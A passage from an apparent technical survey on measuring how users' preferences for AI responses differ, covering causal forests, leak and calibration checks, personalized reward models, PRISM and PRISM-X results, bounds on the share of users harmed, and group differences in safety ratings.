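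Sverdrup and colleagues applied these measures to 2,542 US soldiers, estimating how much low rather than high combat stress reduced post-traumatic stress disorder. They fitted a causal forest on 60% of the soldiers and tested it on the rest. The AUTOC was 0.063 (standard error 0.028, p = 0.02). According to the Qini curve, sparing the 500 soldiers with the largest predicted effects from high combat stress would prevent about 90 cases. Preventing as many by choosing soldiers at random would require sparing 1,300. Nobody assigned combat stress at random, so these figures also depend on the study having recorded every confounder.

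Both measures depend only on the order of the predictions. *Metalearners for Ranking Treatment Effects* (Vanderschueren, Verbeke and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with six imaginary customers. One model's estimates are close to the true effects but put the customers in the wrong order, while another's are less accurate but in the right order. A company with a limited number of discounts needs the right order, but a developer choosing between a detailed and a short answer needs to know whether the effect is above zero. Adding 20 points to every prediction would leave the Qini coefficient unchanged but give nearly everyone the detailed answer, so the developer also needs the calibration regression.

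### Checks for feedback data

When testing estimates for groups, the analyst should hold out whole users, as in cross-fitting. Personal estimates require training on some of a user's ratings, so for these the analyst should hold out whole conversations. The analyst should also hold out each test prompt together with all its responses. If many users judge the same answers about a medicine and the analyst splits their judgments at random, a model can memorize which answer wins.

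A data leak can remain even with both precautions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports one in the released code for LoRe, an earlier method of personalizing reward models. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. Held-out accuracy was about 98% because the test data contained the same marks. It fell to about 59% once both responses had the same format.

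Randomly flipping half of the recorded choices and refitting the model is a good way to find such leaks. If there is no leak, accuracy should fall to 50%. On the corrected data, Eldagla and colleagues got 50.6% for PRISM and 49.8% for Community Alignment. The choices have to be flipped before any formatting, so that the test can detect a leak the formatting introduces. With the faulty code, a model could then still have predicted the random choices from the brackets, which would have kept accuracy above 50%.

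**Shuffled users.** To test whether users' characteristics or history matter, the analyst can shuffle the profiles among users and repeat the analysis many times. If they matter, the real profiles should predict better than nearly all the shuffled ones. Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 shuffles of what PRISM participants had said they valued in AI responses. Participants' own statements did not reliably predict which measured features they rewarded (p = 0.17).

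Eldagla and colleagues tested personal estimates by predicting each user's held-out choices twice, once with reward weights fitted to that user and once with weights fitted to another random user. On artificial data with strong personal tastes, predictions with the user's own weights were more accurate by 40 percentage points. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero. A difference on those datasets could have come from tastes shared within a group, such as experts. Swapping weights only among experts, and only among novices, would test whether tastes also differ between users with similar expertise.

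**Split-half agreement.** If a personal estimate reflects a lasting taste, two halves of a user's data should give similar answers. Suppose each expert has rated eight answers of each kind. The analyst divides each expert's conversations into two halves, estimates her effect in each half, and correlates the two estimates across experts. Each half has four ratings of each kind, so the noise variance is 200, against a true variance of 100. The expected correlation is

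$$r=\frac{100}{100+200}\approx 0.33$$

The Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, converts this into the reliability of the full data, 0.5. This is also the weight that shrinkage gives to a user's own data after eight ratings of each kind. Even perfect predictions could correlate with the estimated effects at no more than 0.71, the square root of the reliability. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses both formulas to judge language models' predictions of survey results. On one measure, a model's predictions correlated 0.47 with half of the human sample, while the two halves correlated only 0.35 with each other. This is possible because the predictions contain no sampling noise.

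The halves should come from different conversations, so that a user's temporary mood is not mistaken for a stable preference. The analyst should also compute the correlation within groups, because the correlation across all users, which would be 0.49 in the example, partly reflects the difference between experts and novices.

Some inconsistency comes from the raters themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated the same response to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. Because the search included only gaps of at least 15 points, it doesn't show how often repeat ratings differ this much.

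Besides randomizing the positions of the two responses, the analyst can check how often each user picks the left one. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI responses, 32 annotators picked the left response 50.8% of the time on average, excluding ties, with a standard deviation between annotators of 5.3 points. With about 49 comparisons each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at least 7 points, so there is no sign that some annotators favored one side. If a model predicts users' choices, swapping the two responses should also change its predicted chance that a user picks the left one from, for example, 70% to 30%. Chen and colleagues ensured this by training on every pair in both orders and using a symmetric scoring rule.

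### How much a null result says

With one rating from each of 400 held-out users, the gap between the top 40% and the rest has a standard error of about 4 points. The perfect model's gap of 20 would almost certainly be significant. The overfitted model's gap of 7.5 would be significant a little less than half the time, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 900 users. If the estimated gap were 2 points, the 95% interval would run from about −6 to +10, which would rule out a gap of 20 for this model but not one of 7.5.

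Even a precise null result applies only to the model and characteristics tested. *HTE I* lists three possible explanations for a null result: too little data, a method that missed the differences, or negligible differences along the recorded characteristics. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that machine learning may miss real differences when there are many characteristics and few people.

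Adding a known effect to the real data shows whether a method could have detected one like it. Eldagla and colleagues divided PRISM's users into two groups and gave them opposite artificial preferences. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so about 15 choices per user were enough to recover these preferences. But they tested no preference weaker than half the typical difference between two responses. Their null result on the real data is therefore evidence against strong personal tastes of a kind their model can represent, though weak ones could still exist.

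Chen and colleagues' results suggest that individual tastes are weak. When they estimated each PRISM participant's feature weights from two halves of that person's conversations, the average correlation was only 0.021. They then simulated participants with stable differences as large as those they had estimated, and got correlations between 0.006 and 0.044. The low agreement is therefore compatible with real differences, although it makes the individual estimates nearly useless. The evidence that the differences exist comes from a statistical model of all participants together. A method with fewer assumptions could not confirm that participants differ in how they weight length, because its interval included zero.

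*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) ran a similar check with simulated participants whose split-half reliability was 0.22, the same as in its experiment. A model that let people weight the same qualities differently did no better than a single model for everyone, even when the simulated participants were built to differ in this way. The paper therefore does not conclude from its experiment that such differences are rare.

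### A protocol for auditors

An auditor with access to the data and code can test someone else's claim of heterogeneous preferences in six steps.

1. Establish whether the claim concerns groups or individuals, which treatment it refers to, and how the system assigned responses. If nobody randomized them or logged the probabilities, passing the later steps does not rule out confounding.
2. Flip half of the choices at random before any processing, and rerun everything. Accuracy clearly above 50% means there is a leak. For ratings, shuffle which response each rating belongs to and check that the calibration slope is near zero.
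3. Refit the model with whole users and whole prompts held out, or whole conversations for personal estimates. Repeat this over many random divisions.
4. Report the calibration slope, the effects in sorted groups and one rank-weighted measure chosen in advance, with standard errors clustered by user. If the claim singles out one of many subgroups, correct for the number tested.
5. If the claim concerns individuals, compute split-half agreement within groups, and compare each user's own estimate with one from another member of the same group.
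6. Plant effects of the claimed size in the data and count how often the tests detect them. If they usually fail, a null result does not refute the claim.

If the slope is clearly above zero and the sorted groups are in the right order, the results support a claim about groups, but a claim about individuals also has to pass the fifth step.

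## What individual data has added to preference prediction

Differences between users can pass every test above and still matter little in practice, if they are small or take too much data to measure. Several teams have tested how much better a system predicts or serves people's preferences when it has data about each person. The improvement on real feedback has been small so far.

### Stable tastes and small gains in PRISM

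Chen and colleagues reanalyzed PRISM to compare what people say they want from AI responses with what they reward. Before rating any responses, participants used sliders to show how much seven attributes, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them. The sample has 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses, with a median of six conversations per person.

The team computed 12 features from the text of each response. Seven approximated the attributes in the survey, and the other five, including length, lists and refusal language, measured things the survey did not cover. Since nobody randomized these features, the results are associations rather than causal effects.

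To measure how much people differ, the team fitted a model in which each participant has a personal weight on a feature, such as answer length, and that weight can vary between the participant's conversations. On average, an answer one standard deviation longer received a rating 0.23 standard deviations higher. The stable personal weights on length had a standard deviation of 0.17. If they follow a normal distribution, 95% of people have weights between −0.10 and 0.56, and about 9% prefer shorter answers. Four other features showed stable differences between people after correction for multiple tests. The largest was for refusal language, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

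Chance is unlikely to explain the differences in how much users reward length. The test statistic for stable differences was 103, whereas it never exceeded 8 in simulated data without such differences. People who habitually write long prompts might also reward length more, but adjusting for this left the figure of 0.17 almost unchanged.

Measuring the weight one person gives a feature is much harder, as the low split-half agreement described earlier showed. Even in simulations with twice the variation in tastes, the two halves of a participant's data correlated at no more than 0.133 on average for any feature.

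The team then predicted which of two responses a person would rate higher in a conversation left out of the training data. A pooled linear model, with the same weights for everyone, ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The table shows how different additions changed the accuracy.

| Addition to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Requests in the person's written feedback on other conversations | +0.13 |
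| The person's past taste for particular AI models | +0.13 |
| Personal feature weights from other conversations | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, combined with response features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| No personal information, but a more flexible pooled model | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means the model predicts one more pair correctly in about 770. The more flexible model, which used gradient boosting, gained one in 90. Written feedback was the only type of personal information whose 95% interval was entirely above zero (0.02 to 0.24), and the team had not adjusted the intervals to account for making 12 comparisons.

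Written feedback probably helped because it was specific. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave less weight to length. The relative importance they had assigned to the seven attributes did not predict this weight. A developer who wants to know what answer length a user prefers should probably ask about it directly.

### Testing personalization on the same people

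In a follow-up experiment, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- **Base:** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta.
- **Pooled:** the base model after further training on all PRISM participants' preferences.
- **Personal:** the base model after training on the same preferences, with a short list of learned numbers for each user.
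- **Prompted:** a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters and instructions that described the user, based on demographics or a summary of past preferences.

| Model | Chosen from four first responses | Rating after the conversation, relative to base | Hypothetical weekly price, relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
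| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on everyone's preferences therefore produced three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings. The remaining 1.5 points were statistically significant, but the difference in first choices was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests. By these estimates, participants would choose the personal model over the pooled one about 53% of the time.

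Every participant tried all four models in random positions on the screen, so differences between participants cannot explain these averages. But the personal and pooled models also differed in their training objective, so the 1.5 points may not come entirely from the personal numbers. Giving some participants another person's numbers would test this, as in the swaps by Eldagla and colleagues.

Length explains part of the gain over the base model. Both models trained on PRISM wrote first responses of about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model, and each extra 100 characters raised the odds of being chosen by 57%. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues still found that the personal model had a significant advantage over the base model on all three measures they checked, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. Because training changed response length, the adjusted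 comparison is no longer randomized.

The pooled model may also be partly personalized already. If people with different tastes ask different questions, a model trained on everyone can learn which answers suit each kind of question. Kirk and colleagues suggest this as one reason the gap between the two models was so small.

### Personalized reward models

The personal model in *PRISM-X* belongs to a family of methods that are the main rival to causal forests and meta-learners. Most of them assume that everyone notices the same features of a response but weights them differently. In the simplest version, user $i$'s reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

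$$r_i(x,y)=w_i\cdot\phi(x,y)$$

The function $\phi$, a neural network trained on all users' choices, turns the prompt and response into a short list of features, and $w_i$ lists user $i$'s weights on those features. The chance that the user prefers A to B is then $\sigma\big(w_i\cdot[\phi(x,A)-\phi(x,B)]\big)$, a Bradley–Terry model for each user. For its personal model, *PRISM-X* trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model, but it also builds each user's numbers from components that all users share.

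*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each user as a blend of $K$ typical users. For a new user, it learns only the $K$ proportions of the blend. With $K=2$ and 10 choices from each new user, PAL correctly predicted about 92% of their other choices on a dataset of Reddit summaries, compared with 55% for an earlier method.

However, these preferences came from a rule based on summary length. Most users preferred longer summaries and the rest preferred shorter ones, so a few choices were enough to identify a user's group, but real preferences are rarely so clear-cut.

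The logistic regression for side-by-side choices described earlier has the same form, except that the analyst chooses the features and the weights depend on the user's recorded characteristics. The two approaches make different assumptions:

| | Causal forests and meta-learners | Personalized reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A response or feature that the analyst defines | Whole texts, described by learned features |
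| Source of differences between users | Recorded characteristics | Each user's own choices |
| Key assumptions | Overlap, and no unrecorded confounders | The same features matter to everyone, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model |
| New users | Estimates available immediately | Several choices needed first |
| Result | An average effect for similar users | A prediction of one user's choices |

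The R- and DR-learners and residualized causal forests adjust for recorded confounders by modeling both the outcome and the assignment, while S- and T-learners model only the outcome. Standard personalized reward models do not model how users came to see particular prompts and responses, so confounded prompts can lead to wrong predictions when a user asks about something new. None of these methods can correct for an unrecorded confounder unless the system assigned responses at random.

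A personalized reward model can also estimate the effect of detail for a single user $i$. The estimate is the average of $w_i\cdot[\phi(x,\text{detailed})-\phi(x,\text{short})]$ over pairs of answers that differ only in how detailed they are. It is on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a user who chooses inconsistently looks the same as one with weak preferences. It is also unreliable if detail and jargon nearly always occurred together in the training data.

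### Eight methods on three datasets

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared eight ways of predicting individual preferences on datasets that differ greatly in how much their users disagree. The methods included a pooled reward model, a separate reward model for each user, a shared model with learned user representations, and a language model given three of the user's earlier choices.

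| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | How often each user agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 artificial personas with opposed tastes | 100% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 human annotators | 49% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models standing in for people | 87% | 33–93% |

Performance differed by up to 36% between methods where users strongly disagreed. The shared model with user representations was the most accurate on all three datasets, outperforming separate models for each user by up to 6%. Nearly all methods performed about equally well on the human annotators, because a model that follows the majority already predicts most of their choices.

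One user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, which the averages do not show. The pooled model failed to capture this user's preferences, the shared model with user representations captured them only partly, and a separate model succeeded. The shared model's efficiency depends on users having something in common, so it helps least with unusual users.

Dong and colleagues also simulated new users. Group Preference Optimization, which learns from many users how to adapt to another, needed only 30 to 300 choices from a new user to come close to the accuracy of a model trained on all of that user's data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was hardly more accurate than using the pooled model.

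In the same study, training an existing reward model on one user's preferences lowered its scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. The declines occurred with preferences from the two synthetic datasets, while scores stayed largely stable with those from the human annotators.

These results show what the methods can do with abundant data from consistent users. The three datasets contain between 53,000 and 333,000 comparisons, and 14 of the 19 users are artificial and never contradict themselves. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods would work for real users who have each made about 20 choices.

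### Predicting choices and writing better responses

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested personalized reward models on PRISM, with 1,232 people for training and 139 new users who had made about 15 choices each. The pooled model predicted 64.5% of the new users' choices correctly, compared with 62.7% for the best personalized method and 62.5% for PAL.

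Even an accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to better responses. Training a separate language model for every user would be too expensive, so Rezk and colleagues studied reward-guided decoding. At each step, the system takes the language model's most likely next words, or parts of words, and picks the one with the highest combined score for probability and predicted reward for that user.

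To see whether this gives people what they want, the team built Pref-LaMP, a test in which the system reads a research paper's abstract and writes a title. The team measured how many words this title shared with the author's own title. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Method | Accuracy at ranking titles | Overlap with the author's title |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
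| LoRE, personalized | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRE with a different training procedure | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| No reward model | – | 45.5 |
| Author's most relevant earlier examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

A gap of almost 20 points in ranking accuracy made no difference to the titles, and one of the most accurate models led to worse titles than using no reward model. Across methods, the correlation between ranking accuracy and overlap was slightly negative.

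One likely reason is that a reward model is trained on complete responses but has to score unfinished ones during decoding. This is probably not the whole explanation, because a method designed to score each word as it appears had similar problems.

Errors in the reward model can also lead the language model to produce text that scores highly without suiting the user. Some earlier studies missed this because they used the same reward model to guide the writing and to score the result. When Rezk and colleagues did the same, the pooled reward model scored the text it had guided as an improvement in 99.9% of cases, although the overlap with authors' titles had barely changed.

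Overlap is also an imperfect measure, because a title can be good without resembling the author's. But the results show that developers cannot choose a personalization method by ranking accuracy alone.

The success of examples in the prompt seems to conflict with *PRISM-X*, where prompting did worst. Its prompts described users without giving examples of their choices, and the prompted models wrote the shortest responses. Dong and colleagues found that putting earlier choices in the prompt worked hardly better than guessing, but their language model was older and had to predict choices rather than write responses. How well prompting works therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, the task and what the prompt contains.

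### How diverse the users need to be

Personalized reward models learn the features and each user's weights together, so they can learn only features that affect at least one user's choices. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang turns this into a condition on user diversity.

Suppose detail and jargon are the only features. Experts in the running example have weights of 6 on detail and 10 on jargon. If novices had weights of 3 and 5, both groups would value the two features in the same proportion. A model could then overstate the detail in a response by 5 units and understate the jargon by 3, and nobody's choices would reveal the mistake:

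$$6\times5-10\times3=0, \qquad 3\times5-5\times3=0$$

The model would still predict both groups' choices correctly, but it could be wrong for a new group with other tastes. With the novices' actual weights of 1 and −15, the same mistake would change their predicted reward by 50, so their choices would reveal it.

In general, if $g$ is the error in the features, the average squared error in users' rewards is

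$$g^\top G\,g, \qquad G=E[w_i w_i^\top]$$

If users' weights vary in every direction, no error $g$ is invisible to everyone. Kang's condition is weaker because it covers only errors that could change which response is best. Under this condition the total loss from poor choices can stay limited, but if it fails, then by Kang's theorem the loss grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices.

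The proofs assume that prompts are independent of users, so they don't cover cases where experts ask different questions from novices. They also assume that the best response is always better than the second best by some minimum margin. Kang's theorem for learning from a fixed dataset, as stated, uses these and other technical assumptions but not diversity, although the abstract presents both results as depending on it. The assumptions may guarantee diversity by themselves, because under them two models that predict nearly the same rewards for everyone must agree on the best response.

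The theorem also does not guarantee that learning is quick. Kang's main simulation ran for 400,000 choices with only 10 users, while PRISM has many users who made few choices each.

### Few direct tests of causal methods

No published study appears to have applied a causal forest or a meta-learner to users' ratings or choices to estimate how the value of AI responses differs between users. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe users' disagreements as heterogeneous treatment effects, but their experiments train reward models. Athey and colleagues propose using their logging design to compare two language models, but do not report results from doing so.

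*Meta-Router* (2025) comes closest to estimating how a response's value differs between users, but the effects it estimates vary between queries instead. It uses R- and DR-learners to combine preference-based evaluations with more reliable ones when deciding which language model should answer a query.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) uses causal forests to study differences between people in experiments on whether personalized AI counterfactuals make distant policy risks feel close. The outcomes are not ratings of responses. The paper calls these analyses exploratory, and one set of forests also includes how often participants accepted the AI's suggestions, which the treatment may have influenced.

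In the PRISM reanalysis, adding users' stated priorities to the boosted model did not improve accuracy. This approach resembles an S-learner, since the model can combine users' characteristics with response features in any way that improves its predictions, so the result is limited evidence of what causal methods might find there. However, S-learners tend to miss small effects, and ranking accuracy does not directly test for effects, so an R-learner or a causal forest might still find differences between groups.

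### Why the gains are small

Little real disagreement, too few judgments per user, poor measurement and unstable tastes could all explain the small gains. For PRISM, a rough calculation separates the first two. If predictions and ratings follow normal distributions, a model that explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in ratings within a conversation orders a random pair correctly with probability

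$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{\pi}\arcsin R$$

The pooled model's accuracy of 65.8% corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.23. Knowing exactly each user's stable weight on length would add $0.17^2\approx0.03$ to $R^2$ and raise accuracy to about 66.9%. Knowing the weights on all five features with stable differences would raise it to about 68%, if the features were unrelated. Knowing these weights perfectly would therefore add only 1 to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

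Six conversations give only a very noisy estimate of a participant's taste for length. In the simulations with realistic variation in tastes, the split-half correlation for length was 0.044, which implies a reliability of about 0.08 for all of a participant's data by the Spearman–Brown formula. The expected gain from personal length weights is about 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from the change of −0.02 that Chen and colleagues found for personal weights on all features. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 would take about 60 conversations per participant, and the gain would still be only about half a point.

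Other evidence also suggests that people in PRISM agree about a lot. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) found that participants generally rated well-reasoned and nuanced responses higher. Preferences for compassion and respect were similar across gender, age and ethnicity. But people who wanted AI to reflect their values put less weight on reasoning and nuance than others did.

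PRISM may understate disagreement because it contains hardly any long answers. If its users differed as strongly as the experts and novices in the running example, knowing each user's group would raise prediction accuracy from 50% to 63% on pairs that differ only in detail.

Simple text features miss some qualities that people value. Participants' stated priorities did not reliably predict which text features they rewarded, but those who cared more about an attribute gave higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on it. Tastes for the missed qualities could therefore add to the 1 to 2.5 points.

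The judgments are also noisy. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated and ranked the same four conversations, but their top-rated model was also their top-ranked one in only 69% of trials. Personal data may also be irrelevant to the question. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), human annotators labeled only about 20% of users' attributes relevant, while language-model judges labeled 40–60% relevant. Tests that rely on such judges may therefore exaggerate how much personal information matters.

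Users' tastes do not seem to change much over the years. When *PRISM-X* showed participants the preferences they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still described them, although daily use of AI had risen from 5% to 32%. Tastes vary more between conversations, but some of this variation follows shared patterns, such as valuing length more on controversial topics. A pooled model can learn these patterns from the prompt alone.

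## Finding groups of users whom a response harms

Data about individual users may do little for the average user but matter a great deal to a few. If a response lowers the ratings of 2% of users by 20 points each and leaves the rest unchanged, the mean rating falls by only 0.4 points. To find such a group, a developer needs an outcome measure that can detect harm and far more data than is needed to estimate an average.

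### Dislike and harm

Novices in the running example rate the detailed answer 8 points lower than the short one, but the lower rating doesn't show that the detailed answer harms them. If the question is about a medicine and only the detailed answer warns against drinking alcohol, a novice may find that answer tedious and still be better off for reading it.

Users can also like something that does them no good. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activations of a Llama model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which included joking, showing emotion and confiding in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday. On a 100-point scale, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 7 points more engaging than the versions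 steered the other way. After a month, the two groups' emotional health did not differ (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). The gap in engagement ratings had shrunk from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, so early ratings also overstated how much people would like the model later.

Some outcomes come closer to harm than a preference does, though each has a weakness.

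| Outcome | What it can show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety ratings | Whether people think a response could hurt someone | They record an opinion, often from somebody other than the user |
| Later wellbeing, such as loneliness | Whether users are worse off weeks afterwards | A single response rarely has a measurable effect, and some users drop out |
| Errors acted upon, such as a wrong dose | The damage itself | They are rare, and the developer seldom learns what the user did |

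Whether a group counts as harmed also depends on whom it is compared with. In the same trial, people who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). But they did no worse than a separate sample who had talked to the AI only once, while the politics group did better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional-topics group missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed, although they did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

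### Groups chosen in advance and groups found in the data

An analyst can name the groups to test before seeing any results, for example because a doctor expects long answers to confuse people who read them in a second language. The list has to be short. If a response harms nobody and the analyst runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

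The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each must pass at 0.25%. Kirk and colleagues instead controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among reported findings. Their method misses fewer real effects but produces more false alarms.

Causal trees and forests can search for harmed groups that nobody thought to list in advance, because they split users where the effect differs. The analyst can look for what the users with the most negative predicted effects have in common. But the most extreme of many estimates are usually extreme partly by chance, as with the splits of a single tree.

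The remedy is to confirm the finding with data that played no part in the search:

1. Set aside a random half of the users before the analysis starts.
2. Search the other half freely, and write down a definition of the suspected group that a stranger could apply.
3. Estimate the effect on that group once, using only the users set aside.

Honest trees separate the data in a similar way, but they don't protect an analyst who reads through a finished forest's estimates and reports the worst one. If the analyst changes the definition after step 3, they have to repeat the confirmation with new users.

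### How much data a harmed group requires

Suppose $N$ users each rate one answer, half of them the detailed one and half the short one, and ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The estimated average effect has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. If we split the users into two equal halves, such as men and women, the effect in each half has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{N/2}$. The difference between the two effects is noisier still:

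$$\sqrt{2}\times\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N/2}}=\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The standard error of the difference in effect between two halves of the users is twice that of the average effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference between halves takes four times as many users as detecting an average effect of the same size. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, it takes 16 times as many.

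Harm is harder to detect in smaller groups. In a trial of 10,000 users, a group of 2% has 200 members, of whom 100 see each answer. With $\sigma=20$, the standard error of the estimated effect on them is $20\sqrt{2/100}\approx2.8$ points. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect has to be 2.8 times the standard error, or about 8 points.

| What the analyst tests in a trial of 10,000 | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
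|---|---|
| The average effect on everyone | 1.1 points |
| The difference between two equal halves | 2.2 points |
| The effect on one group of 2% | 7.9 points |
| The same, corrected for 20 tests | 10.9 points |
| The same group, one test, with half the users set aside for confirmation | 11.2 points |

A smaller effect can still reach significance by chance, but the estimate will then be too large. If the true effect on the 2% group is −4 points, the trial has about a 29% chance of detecting it. Only estimates below −5.5 count as significant, so any detection would overstate the harm by at least 39%.

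Recruiting more people from the suspected group helps much more than enlarging the whole trial. With 1,000 members of that group instead of 200, the smallest detectable effect falls from 8 points to 3.5.

### Bounds on the share of people made worse off

A treatment that benefits a group on average can still harm some of its members. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) asks how many people could be harmed when the outcome is either good or bad. He defines the fraction negatively affected as the share of people who would do well without the treatment and badly with it.

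Suppose that 60% of users take their medicine correctly after a detailed answer and 50% after a short one. The detailed answer might help 10% of users and harm nobody, or it might help 50% and harm 40%. It can't harm more than 40%, because only 40% of users take their medicine incorrectly after the detailed answer. The data fit any share of users harmed from 0 to 40%, and a larger trial would not narrow this range.

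Knowing more about the users can narrow it. Let $\mu_1(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$ be the shares of users with characteristics $x$ who do well with and without the treatment. Kallus proves that the tightest possible bounds are

$$E\big[\max\{\mu_0(X)-\mu_1(X),\,0\}\big]\;\le\;\text{share harmed}\;\le\;E\big[\min\{\mu_0(X),\,1-\mu_1(X)\}\big]$$

If fewer people in a group do well with the treatment than without it, the treatment must have harmed at least as many people as the difference, which gives the lower bound. A harmed person would do well without the treatment and badly with it, so the upper bound is the smaller of the shares of people who would do each.

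Now suppose half of the users are fluent in the language of the answer and half are not.

| Users | Do well after the detailed answer | Do well after the short answer | Share harmed by detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 90% | 30% | 0–10% |
| Not fluent | 30% | 70% | 40–70% |
| Everyone | 60% | 50% | 20–40% |

The overall rates are the same as before, but we now know that the detailed answer harms at least 20% of all users. Even if each group got the answer that suits it better on average, Kallus's formula for this case shows that up to 20% of users could still do badly with the answer they get and well with the other. We can know the exact share harmed only in degenerate cases, where people's characteristics fully determine the outcome of at least one of the two answers.

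An analyst who estimates the lower bound by adding up the estimated drops in every group with a negative estimated effect will find harm in pure noise. If the answer affects nobody and each group's estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points, this method gives a lower bound of about 4% of users worse off. Choosing the groups in one half of the data and measuring the drop in the other half avoids the problem. If the analyst picks the wrong groups, the bound will be lower than it could be, but still correct apart from ordinary sampling error. Kallus's own estimator similarly gives wider but still valid bounds when the prediction models are wrong.

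### How groups judge toxic and unsafe responses

Safety ratings are the easiest of these outcomes to collect. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), an early study of how these ratings vary, had 123 Americans each judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Differences between groups therefore can't come from what they read. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, each conversation had 104 ratings, compared with three to five in most annotation projects.

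The majority of raters disagreed with a safety expert on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. A developer's count of unsafe responses will therefore depend heavily on whose judgment defines harm.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the conversations, in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters considered the conversation unsafe. On its own, that gap is significant (p ≈ 0.02), but among 350 conversations, about 17 would show a significant gap by chance. The history of racist violence makes this gap believable, and showing similar conversations to new raters would test it properly.

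For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities. The responses came from a model without safety training.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 18% lower for toxicity, 21% lower for stereotypical bias |
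| Conservatives | Liberals | 28% higher for sensitivity, 27% higher for emotional awareness |
| Black participants | White participants | 58% higher for sensitivity, 44% higher for emotional awareness |
| Ages 51–60 | Ages 18–30 | 41% lower for helpfulness |

These differences are probably smaller than the percentages make them sound. The percentages come from an ordinal regression, which normally expresses differences as odds. If so, 18% lower odds would turn a 50% chance of a high toxicity rating into 45%, and 58% higher odds would turn it into 61%. Agreement within groups was also low, ranging from 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Knowing someone's group therefore helps little in predicting how that person will judge a response.

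The table also shows how groups rate responses in general, not how much they would gain or lose if one response replaced another. A group that rates every response as less toxic than other groups do could still have the same treatment effects as they have.

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models separately on each group's feedback. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' rather than conservatives' feedback, or on White rather than Black participants' feedback, raised emotional awareness by about 5 points. Choices about the method had larger effects. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 points when training on the majority's verdict.

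Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The experiment shows that feedback from different groups changes models in different ways, but not that any of the models served a group badly, because the groups did not rate the trained models.

### Trials of harm to chatbot users

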